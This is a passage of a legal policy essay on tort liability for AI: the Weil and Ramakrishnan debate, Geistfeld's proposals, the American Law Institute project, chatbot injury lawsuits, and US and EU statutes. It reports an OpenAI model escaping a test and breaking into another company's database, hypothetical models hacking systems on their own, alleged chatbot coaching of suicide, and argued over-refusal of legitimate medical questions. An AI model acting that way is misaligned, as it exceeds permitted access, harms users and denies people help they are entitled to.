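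Training an AI model produces a vast array of numbers that nobody can read, unlike ordinary software, which programmers write line by line. If a model gives dangerous advice, an expert witness may be unable to find the faulty part. The torts scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin feared that lawsuits over self-driving cars would become expensive arguments about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers this fear overblown. Courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they decide whether a driver was careless without examining the driver's brain.

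Several firms may share the blame. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a software company, which adapts it for hospitals. A hospital installs it, a doctor follows its wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. The developer may know nothing about hospitals, and the hospital cannot inspect the model.

A firm that makes software for reading X-rays can list most of the ways the software might go wrong, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the same for its model. Many of the worst uses are crimes committed by other people, and a model that is good for learning programming is also useful to thieves who want to learn it.

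AI could also cause far larger losses than exploding bottles. A model that helped someone release a dangerous virus could cause more harm than any developer could pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 article on frontier AI, points out that commercial insurers cannot cover human extinction.

### Weil's damages for disasters that have not happened

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out a plan based on liability. He has since retitled the article, which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027. A shorter version, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current law. First, injured people have to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody knows what precaution would have worked. Second, a developer that could cause a trillion dollars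 of harm can lose only what it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

Weil would close the first gap with strict liability. Courts already impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Lawyers in Georgia made a similar comparison for cars in 1907 and lost, because the court thought the danger came from the driver. Weil's argument is stronger than theirs when a model does something harmful that nobody asked it to do.

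For the second gap he would use punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a follow-up post, describes the goal. Developers should expect to pay out roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Since nobody can collect after the worst disasters, they would pay for that risk in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents with related causes. In its simplest form, that goal implies this calculation:

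*punitive award = (chance of the disaster × loss nobody could collect) ÷ chance of the smaller accident*

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster with $1 trillion in uncollectable losses, which makes the expected uncollectable loss $10 million. The model also has a 1% chance of breaking into a company's computers on its own and doing $5 million of damage. The punitive award for that break-in would be $10 million divided by 1%, or $1 billion. The developer would expect to pay $10.05 million in total, which equals the expected harm from both events.

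Weil would adjust the award for how closely the risk of small break-ins is connected to the risk of disaster. Otherwise a developer could escape the lawsuits by training the model to avoid small break-ins, while leaving the chance of disaster almost unchanged. If the cheapest way to halve the break-ins would reduce the risk of disaster by only 5%, the court might award a tenth of the full amount.

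Weil concedes that the plan would work badly if smaller accidents were rare. If the break-in had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the award would have to be $100 billion, which could bankrupt the developer. He would also require developers to buy liability insurance before training or releasing advanced systems. An insurer might then refuse to cover a model that its developer was too eager to release.

#### Whether a court could do it

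Current law does not allow such awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not occurred. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but considers legislation more likely. The Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid. The award in the break-in example is 200 times the compensation.

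*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional problem and adds practical ones. Accidents clearly connected to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and a developer may learn little about what to fix from a huge award over a different kind of accident. The article proposes that the government insure the largest risks itself, charge each developer according to its risk, and return the money to the industry for safety research.

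Juries would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Weil replies, in an essay that LawAI republished, that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate. That is true, but a regulator can require a safeguard based on a rough estimate, while under Weil's plan a tenfold error in the estimate produces a tenfold error in the award.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

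Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. A model that explains medicine may help millions of people who pay little or nothing for it, but under strict liability its developer would pay for everyone the model harmed. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, Ramakrishnan argues, it would make the model refuse such questions far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

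Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes paying for those benefits through subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles one type of question. A developer with a large research grant would still save money by having its model refuse to discuss doses. A subsidy for particular answers might work, but Congress is unlikely to create one. This objection is strong against strict liability for everything a model does, but weaker against a rule confined to the most dangerous capabilities, since few people need help designing a virus.

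Ramakrishnan thinks even that narrower rule would be hard for courts to adopt. Courts have generally refused to call selling a gun abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses it. Under the third Restatement, an activity in common use cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous, so the argument for applying the rule to AI weakens as more developers build powerful models. It is also unclear which capabilities should count. A model that attacks a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software may help defenders more than attackers.

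#### Could a developer be careless just by releasing a model?

In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argued that negligence law cannot deal with AI behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. A developer has not failed to take a precaution if none would have stopped the accident. Courts usually ask only whether someone drove carefully, not whether he should have driven at all.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no lawsuit in which a developer argued that it could not have prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. A jury would probably treat that argument as an admission of fault. But *Lance* sets a demanding standard, and the third Restatement lets judges refuse to hear claims that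 simply making a product was negligent. Negligence would also be harder to prove for a model that millions of people find useful than for a drug with no proper use.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. Weil points out that someone who proves a developer skipped a safety test must still prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. Guido Calabresi, a law professor who had become a judge, relaxed it in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). He held that a jury could infer causation if an act was wrongful because it made a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happened.

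Victims of a cyberattack must first prove which model the attacker used. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of its use, but anyone can download a published model and use it unobserved. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would reward publishing a dangerous model, because victims could rarely trace an attack to it. Under negligence, publishing the model would itself count against the developer.

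#### Two changes to negligence law

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law needs reform. It currently gives people little protection against purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly tested sales program defrauded a customer, the customer might recover nothing, because the program is not a legal person and the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss. He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release systems that do things the law would treat as serious wrongs if a human did them. In one of his examples, a model repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, and the owner has no claim under *Intel v. Hamidi*, the decision that protected mass emails.

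The second change would make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer the developer's negligence from the chatbot's behaviour alone, much as juries once did with exploding bottles. The developer could still defend itself by showing it had taken care. In *Escola*, Traynor objected that this kind of inference was in effect strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that it preserves some reward for careful developers, but the size of that reward would depend on how often juries believed them.

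He prefers this to product liability, which generally covers only things a business has sold or distributed. Product liability would not apply if thieves stole a poorly guarded model or if a developer used one only inside the company. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's database. OpenAI had not sold that model to anyone, but negligence law could still apply.

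### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model, without a safety programme, has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The first three columns below follow from his figures. The last two show what the developer would expect to spend on safety and lose in lawsuits, ignoring insurance and damage to its reputation.

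| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Programme plus expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if courts accept this programme as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

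The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Negligence does better if courts require the advanced programme. The developer would then choose that programme because it would cost $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one, which would leave the developer liable.

But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one, since $60 million is much less than $200 million. On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence creates a large enough incentive only for the advanced programme, although he thinks it would encourage both of the stronger ones.

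Weil's punitive damages could fill that gap. Suppose the developer also faces a 10% chance of a smaller, related accident under the basic programme, 5% under the advanced one and 1% under the comprehensive one. Under his calculation, the award would be about $19.5 billion, which would bankrupt the developer. That risk raises the programmes' expected costs under strict liability to about $560 million, $325 million and $255 million respectively, making the comprehensive programme the cheapest. The result depends on smaller accidents being fairly common and on the same precautions preventing both kinds of accident.

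Other writers would change who pays. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows nuclear power law in proposing that the developer alone be strictly liable for listed catastrophes, up to a cap. The article points out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap may add little incentive for recklessness, and a known limit makes the risk easier to insure. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan under which all the leading developers would share any damages that one of them could not pay. Riskier firms would pay more, as riskier banks do for deposit insurance in the United States. Each developer would have a reason to watch its competitors, though a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all.

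Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough. Lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating its own risks, since the results may become evidence against it. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought direct regulation might be premature. Now he wants independent experts or officials to check developers' safety work before any harm occurs, because dangerous capabilities are emerging. He and Weil still disagree about which liability rule to use, but they are closer than they were on whether liability can be the main way to regulate AI.

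### Geistfeld on insurance and imperfect safeguards

Geistfeld's first argument, which concerns ordinary injuries, is that scholars who favour strict liability for AI ignore how much it costs to compensate people through liability insurance. Many torts scholars favour strict liability because carelessness will be so hard to prove. The argument appears in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists beside the project.

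Suppose AI errors injure 1,000 people a year, causing each $10,000 in losses, and no reasonable precaution would have prevented these errors. If the victims' health insurers spend 15 cents on administration for every dollar they pay out, the overhead is $1.5 million. If lawyers and liability insurers spend 80 cents per dollar, strict liability raises the overhead to $8 million. Customers would pay the difference through higher prices, and the number of injuries would stay the same.

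Geistfeld's argument is less persuasive for people who lack health insurance or lose wages. Gregory Keating's account of enterprise liability suggests another reply, which is that those who profit from a risk should pay for it even if another arrangement would be cheaper. Geistfeld's argument also has little bearing on the largest disasters Weil considers, which no health insurer could pay for either.

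#### The "perfection tax"

In July 2026 Geistfeld returned to section 402A, the 1964 rule on defective products, in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. The third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's intended design, and it treats a malfunction in much the same way. Under this approach, an airbag that inflates when its sensors detect the forces its maker intended has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt.

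An AI developer, by contrast, often gives a safeguard a goal, such as filtering out harmful content. Any harmful answer that gets through then departs from what the developer intended, however good the filter is. Suppose one company's chatbot has no filter and gives 100 dangerous answers in a million, while a rival's filter reduces that to five. The rival would be strictly liable for those five, but none of the first company's 100 would count as a malfunction, so people injured by them would have to prove that the design was defective. Geistfeld calls this penalty on safeguards a "perfection tax".

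He proposes asking whether a product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People who have received an adequate warning do not expect a filter to catch everything, so an occasional failure would not by itself make the developer liable. He argues that section 402A originally set this test, building on Michael Green's view that its drafters had obvious failures in mind rather than a particular type of defect.

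That history is disputed, and Geistfeld acknowledges the common assumption that the drafters wrote the section for manufacturing defects. A court could still adopt Geistfeld's test because it works. The warning is the test's weak point because developers could warn users about almost everything and leave judges to decide which warnings were adequate.

Ramakrishnan also objects that tests based on consumers' expectations can fail people who never used the product. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company that made fertiliser of the kind used in the bomb. In 1998 an appeals court rejected their product claim, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Someone whose bank closes after an AI-assisted cyberattack might lose for the same reason. Ramakrishnan would consider the expectations of society as a whole.

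The two drafters' ideas also conflict on a smaller point. One of Ramakrishnan's suggested definitions of a malfunction is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions, which is the definition that worries Geistfeld. The conflict is manageable because, under Ramakrishnan's rule, a malfunction only gets the case to a jury and does not make the developer automatically liable.

### The institute's project

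The American Law Institute chose to write Principles because, as Geistfeld said in 2024, there were not yet enough cases to restate. It limited the project to bodily injury and property damage, leaving copyright, defamation and privacy to its other projects. This makes the work manageable but excludes the defrauded customer's loss in Ramakrishnan's example and the purely emotional harm that chatbots can cause.

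Geistfeld describes the project's goal as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require", according to *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of an interview with him. That approach suits Ramakrishnan's proposals, which extend old doctrines a little, better than it suits punitive damages for disasters that have not happened. The open questions include whether AI is a product or a service and how to divide responsibility among developers, the firms that adapt their models, and users.

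The project page for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including judges, lawyers who sue companies, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list also includes Green, Keating, Catherine Sharkey, who is a prominent supporter of product liability for AI, and Michael Traynor, a former president of the institute and the son of the judge who wrote the *Escola* concurrence. Weil is not listed. Companies that help shape a text may be less likely to fight it later, but critics could say that the industry wrote its own rules.

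The reporters for the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* had preliminary drafts under discussion by May 2026. A meeting notice lists an online discussion of a draft for June 26. Only members and participants can read the drafts. The public project page records the decision to start work in 2024 but gives no date for a vote on the text or for completion.

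Meanwhile, the reporters are also publishing for a wider audience. The ALI Adviser, a website about the institute's projects, promotes their articles and Geistfeld's casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, with a note that posts do not necessarily represent the institute's position. If a court adopts an idea from one of these articles, the reporters could later cite the decision in the Principles as existing law, and readers would need to check where the court got the idea. Prosser did something similar when he cited a court that had taken the four privacy torts from his treatise.

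### Whether the institute still has its 1964 authority

Most states quickly followed the institute on section 402A, but the institute has since lost some standing with judges. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), a dispute over river water, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that modern Restatements were "of questionable value" because their drafters had stopped describing the law and now promoted their own hopes for it. He would have given such proposals no more weight than "the recommendations of any respected lawyer or scholar". The majority relied on the Restatement anyway. George Priest had made a similar complaint about Prosser thirty years earlier.

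State legislatures have gone further. In 2018 the institute approved a Restatement on liability insurance, which insurers thought favoured their customers. Ohio passed a law that year declaring that the Restatement was not the state's public policy. Arkansas and North Dakota passed laws against it in 2019, and Texas declared that none of the institute's Restatements controlled its courts. These laws are better evidence of insurers' lobbying power than of a general loss of trust in the institute. They still matter for AI because large technology companies could ask legislatures for similar laws. Tom Baker, the chief drafter of the insurance Restatement, is taking part in the AI project.

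The copyright Restatement caused a dispute inside the institute. Four law professors resigned from the project in May 2025, and several other participants followed within days, including Keith Kupferschmid, the head of the Copyright Alliance. He accused the drafters of presenting "a restrictive and warped view of copyright" and said that about half of the advisers and liaisons had left or were leaving. He represents copyright owners, so his opinion of the text is predictable, but resignations on that scale are unusual. The institute's members still approved the text on May 20. In February 2026, Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sent the institute's director fourteen questions about the project.

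A federal statute governs copyright, so opponents of that Restatement could turn to Congress and the Copyright Office. State judges make most tort law, and they can adopt a rule they find useful even if the institute labels its work "Principles", as Pennsylvania's supreme court did with the institute's principles on corporate governance.

The greater difference from 1964 is that scholars of AI disagree about the basic liability rule, whereas most torts professors supported Section 402A. Manufacturers' lawyers also offered little opposition then, while the companies affected by AI rules are rich and well organised. The institute's approval could still persuade a judge with no precedent to follow, but it is less likely to settle the question nationally.

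The time needed to finish the AI volume may also reduce its influence. The copyright Restatement took more than ten years from start to approval. Ballard Spahr expects courts and policymakers to face these questions long before the AI volume is finished. Until then, judges can read Geistfeld's and Ramakrishnan's articles, but those don't have the institute's approval.

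## AI injury suits, liability bills and safety statutes so far

American courts are already hearing the kinds of claims that the American Law Institute's AI project covers. In the best-known ruling, from May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot app was a product. Her opinion cites one law review article, only to define a large language model, and relies much more on Restatements and earlier cases. Legislators have drawn on academics more than judges have, though mainly through expert panels and rarely through journal articles.

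### Whether a chatbot is a product

Character A.I. is an app where people message chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. According to a complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he fell in love with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, grew withdrawn and quit his basketball team. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after messaging the chatbot for the last time. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power and later licensed its model.

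In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued that the app was a service, so strict product liability could not apply. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) rejected part of that argument. Judge Anne Conway started from section 402A, which Florida's supreme court adopted in 1976. The section does not define a product, and its comments only give examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The third Restatement defines products as tangible goods, but also counts other things that people distribute and use in a "sufficiently analogous" way.

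Conway then turned to earlier cases, in which courts had refused to treat words, pictures and ideas as products when families blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* or a violent video game for a death. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge let someone hit by a Lyft driver sue over Lyft's app, because the complaint was that the app distracted drivers, regardless of the ideas it conveyed. Conway made the same distinction, treating Character A.I. as a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her ruling is narrower than the title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests.

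The distinction between design and content is hard to apply to a chatbot. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, which is design, and that a chatbot had made remarks about suicide, which is content. She also complained that the company had programmed its characters to imitate human habits such as stammering. Conway treated that as design, but the stammering reached Sewell only as words on a screen. A film studio chooses all the dialogue before anyone sees the film, whereas a chatbot's developer chooses the training and settings that produce the dialogue. A lawyer can therefore turn almost any objection to what a chatbot wrote into an objection to how its developer built it.

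The order in *Garcia* cited legal journal scholarship, but it had no further effect on the case. Conway used it to define a language model, and she could have found a definition in many other places. Outside groups filed an amicus brief supporting Garcia, but the order mentions the brief only once and does not discuss it. A paper on the risks of language models by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues had slightly more effect. Garcia's complaint quoted it on people's tendency to find meaning in text produced by a machine, and Conway repeated the complaint's version of that idea when she described the alleged defect.

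The Restatements had much more influence. Conway applied section 402A because Florida had adopted it decades earlier. The rule that might make Google liable as a component maker came from a Florida case that relied on the third Restatement. She also cited a federal judge in California who had found some features of social media platforms "analogizable to tangible personal property", which closely echoes that Restatement's definition of a product. Courts adopted the Restatements' rules, which then spread through later decisions. It is harder to call the Restatements decisive, because Conway also let Garcia sue for negligence, a claim that does not depend on whether the app is a product.

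The separation of design from content probably owes more to practising lawyers. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, so lawyers for people hurt through online platforms began to sue over how the platforms worked. In 2019 an appeals court rejected this approach in a case against the dating app Grindr. In 2021 another court accepted it in a suit by parents who blamed their sons' fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as applying the reasoning of the later social media cases to a chatbot.

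Conway's order has limited authority because she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court reviewed her reasoning. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope" but would still lead their lawyers to bring more suits, and many more did follow.

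### The suits against OpenAI and Google

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who killed himself. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts developed that test from Prosser's comments on section 402A, so his work still influences pleadings, whether or not they cite him. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, found that most chatbot suits also relied on long-established legal theories.

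Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes a suit in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his son into planning violence and then coached him to kill himself. In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that a chatbot's changing output is not a suitable target for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

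In other cases the user hurt somebody else, which makes it harder to show that the developer owed the victim a duty. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge let one such case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, continue alongside the state cases. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether OpenAI was liable. In Florida, a widow is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

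Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed suits on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation in October was that the company had made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. A court can decide whether a company misled its customers without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

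Iowa's suit includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Ramakrishnan argued that product liability would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, so this count may show what other law can do about such models. Nothing in the public record connects Iowa's lawyers with his work, and the overlap is too slight to grade.

#### What the social media trials add

The social media cases are further along. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge let the verdict stand in June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

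That court had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claims proceed, so the verdict does not depend on the question that Conway answered. The verdict is consistent with Ramakrishnan's view that ordinary negligence law is adequate for a new technology, but his AI article came out long after the 2023 ruling and cannot have influenced it.

Federal courts are hearing related claims from schools. In February 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's suit against four social media companies. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 other districts have similar claims. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, so fewer of its cases will produce an appellate ruling.

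### Section 230 and the First Amendment

In September 2026, a judge found that section 230 barred claims against Google over scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs, who may file an amended complaint, said Google had advertised its app store as safe while fraudsters used apps in it to steal money. The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of false claims about safety, but their case differs because OpenAI's own model wrote the messages they object to, while outsiders made the apps in Google's store.

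Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that section 230 would not protect text an AI system had composed, but a remark at oral argument has even less authority than dictum. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss section 230, so the case is not precedent on it.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. The *Garcia* defendants argued that users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She looked mainly to a 2024 concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a case about how social media companies choose which posts to show. Barrett had written that an algorithm built to remove posts expressing a particular view carries out the company's own expressive choice, but asked whether the same was true if the company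 let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful. Conway thought chatbot output looked more like the work of such a tool, but she left open whether that output was speech.

Free speech has come up again as an issue in the Florida State University shooting case. The widow suing OpenAI told the court in October that free speech could not excuse the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

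Separating design from content does not help in a libel case, because the alleged harm comes from the content itself. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have such a case dismissed. Law professor Eugene Volokh had argued in a 2023 article that AI companies could be liable for libel. It is unclear whether his article affected the ruling, since people were suing over false statements long before AI.

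### American bills and statutes

Garcia also testified in September 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Her written testimony (Garcia 2025) cites her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss and Conway's order. Thirteen days after the hearing, Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue under federal law for harm that AI causes. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, calls it the first federal bill to explicitly classify AI systems as products.

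The timing suggests that the hearing helped the bill, although its sponsors may have started drafting earlier. Catherine Sharkey and other scholars also want courts to treat AI as a product, but so do the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public record does not show whose argument the drafters used.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status | Influence of scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treats AI systems as products and lets injured people sue | Introduced in 2025 | Too little evidence |
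| Rhode Island S 358 | Makes developers strictly liable to some injured bystanders | Did not pass in 2025 | Possible adoption of Weil's approach |
| California SB 813 | Gives certified developers some protection in injury suits | Stalled in 2025 | Possible adoption of Hadfield's approach |
| California SB 243 | Requires safeguards on companion chatbots and lets injured users sue | In force since January 2026 | Too little evidence |
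| California SB 1047 | Requires reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Vetoed in 2024 | None shown |
| California SB 53 | Requires published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Adoption of an expert report |
| New York RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 | Spread from California |

(S and SB stand for Senate Bill.)

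#### Liability

The Rhode Island bill would have applied when a model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it, and that the user neither intended nor foresaw. Weil had argued for strict liability in much the same situation. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend against an injury suit. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a similar market in private regulators in 2019. Both ideas are distinctive enough that the scholarship probably influenced the bills, but the only evidence is the resemblance.

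The liability rules California did enact are more modest. A 2025 statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system acted autonomously. SB 243 lets people recover at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. Garcia campaigned for SB 243, as victims had for the laws on intimate images, but no professor has a documented role in it comparable to Mary Anne Franks's role in those laws.

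#### Catastrophic risks

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The "reasonable care" standard comes from the tort of negligence, but that does not show that a tort scholar proposed it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, led by a computer scientist, was one of the bill's sponsors. Lawrence Lessig, who had debated Easterbrook about the law of cyberspace, signed a letter supporting the bill with three prominent AI researchers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

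Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor who had sat on California's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener amended his next bill, SB 53, to reflect the report, and the statute's findings mention the group's recommendations.

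SB 53 is the best documented case of academic influence on an American AI statute. It adopted the expert group's recommendations on transparency and incident reports, but the whistleblower protections were already in the bill before the group published its first draft in March 2025. It is doubtful that the report was decisive, because large developers were already publishing their safety plans and a weaker bill was the obvious next step after a veto. The governor also chose the experts. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million but gives people injured by AI no new right to sue, so the debate between Weil and Ramakrishnan had no visible effect on it.

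Part of these statutes appears to come from another source, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a measure of the total calculation used in training. The order used the same number and phrase, as did the earlier SB 1047, so Wiener's drafters evidently copied them from the order. Academics may have influenced the order itself, since a large group of policy researchers, some of them employed by AI companies, had suggested earlier in 2023 that governments use training computation to decide which models to regulate.

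New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made it less strict and brought it close to SB 53, then signed it that December. California's expert report therefore affected New York's law indirectly, through SB 53.

#### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. In 2025 House Republicans tried to block most of them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Goldman had thought it might protect AI companies from suits like Garcia's, depending on its final wording. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI regulation. According to Legal News Monitor, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force by January 10, 2026 to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force needs a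 court to find a law unconstitutional or Congress to override it.

### Europe's new product liability law

Law professors had a clearer role in European legislation. A 1985 directive made manufacturers in the European Community strictly liable for defective products, but left unclear whether software was a product. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked a group of mostly legal academics to consider new technologies. The EU partly followed the recommendations in their 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, when it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024.

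| Recommendation in the 2019 report | Revised directive |
|---|---|
| Producers should be strictly liable for defective digital products as well as physical ones | Software, including AI, is a product |
| They should answer for defects that appear later, while they still control updates | Largely adopted |
| Courts should ease the burden of proof when the technology makes a claim too hard to prove | Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect or its effect |
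| Producers should not escape liability because nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Producers keep this defence, though countries may limit it |
| Operators of risky technology in public places should be strictly liable | Left out |

The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

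The match is close enough to count as adoption, and the rules will apply in 27 countries once national laws follow. It is less clear that the report was decisive. The Commission was already reviewing the 1985 directive, and software had become so common in cars and household goods that leaving it out would have been hard to defend. The experts probably had more effect on the rules about updates and evidence, which do not follow from calling software a product. Legislators rejected the experts' advice on the defence for undiscoverable defects, which matters a great deal for AI because developers often cannot predict what a model will do.

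European courts may face the same difficulty as Conway. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. A patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice will have to argue that the software was at fault, not just the information.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. To address the problem of proof that the 2019 group had identified, the directive would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's breach of a duty of care had caused an AI system's harmful output. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, urged the EU in a 2024 study for the European Parliament to broaden the proposal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Academic ideas had shaped the text, but much like the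 American software contract law UCITA, it lacked enough political support.

European work may also reach American courts through the American Law Institute's AI project, because Geistfeld edited a 2022 book on liability for AI and software with three members of the 2019 group.

### Rules from companies and the executive branch

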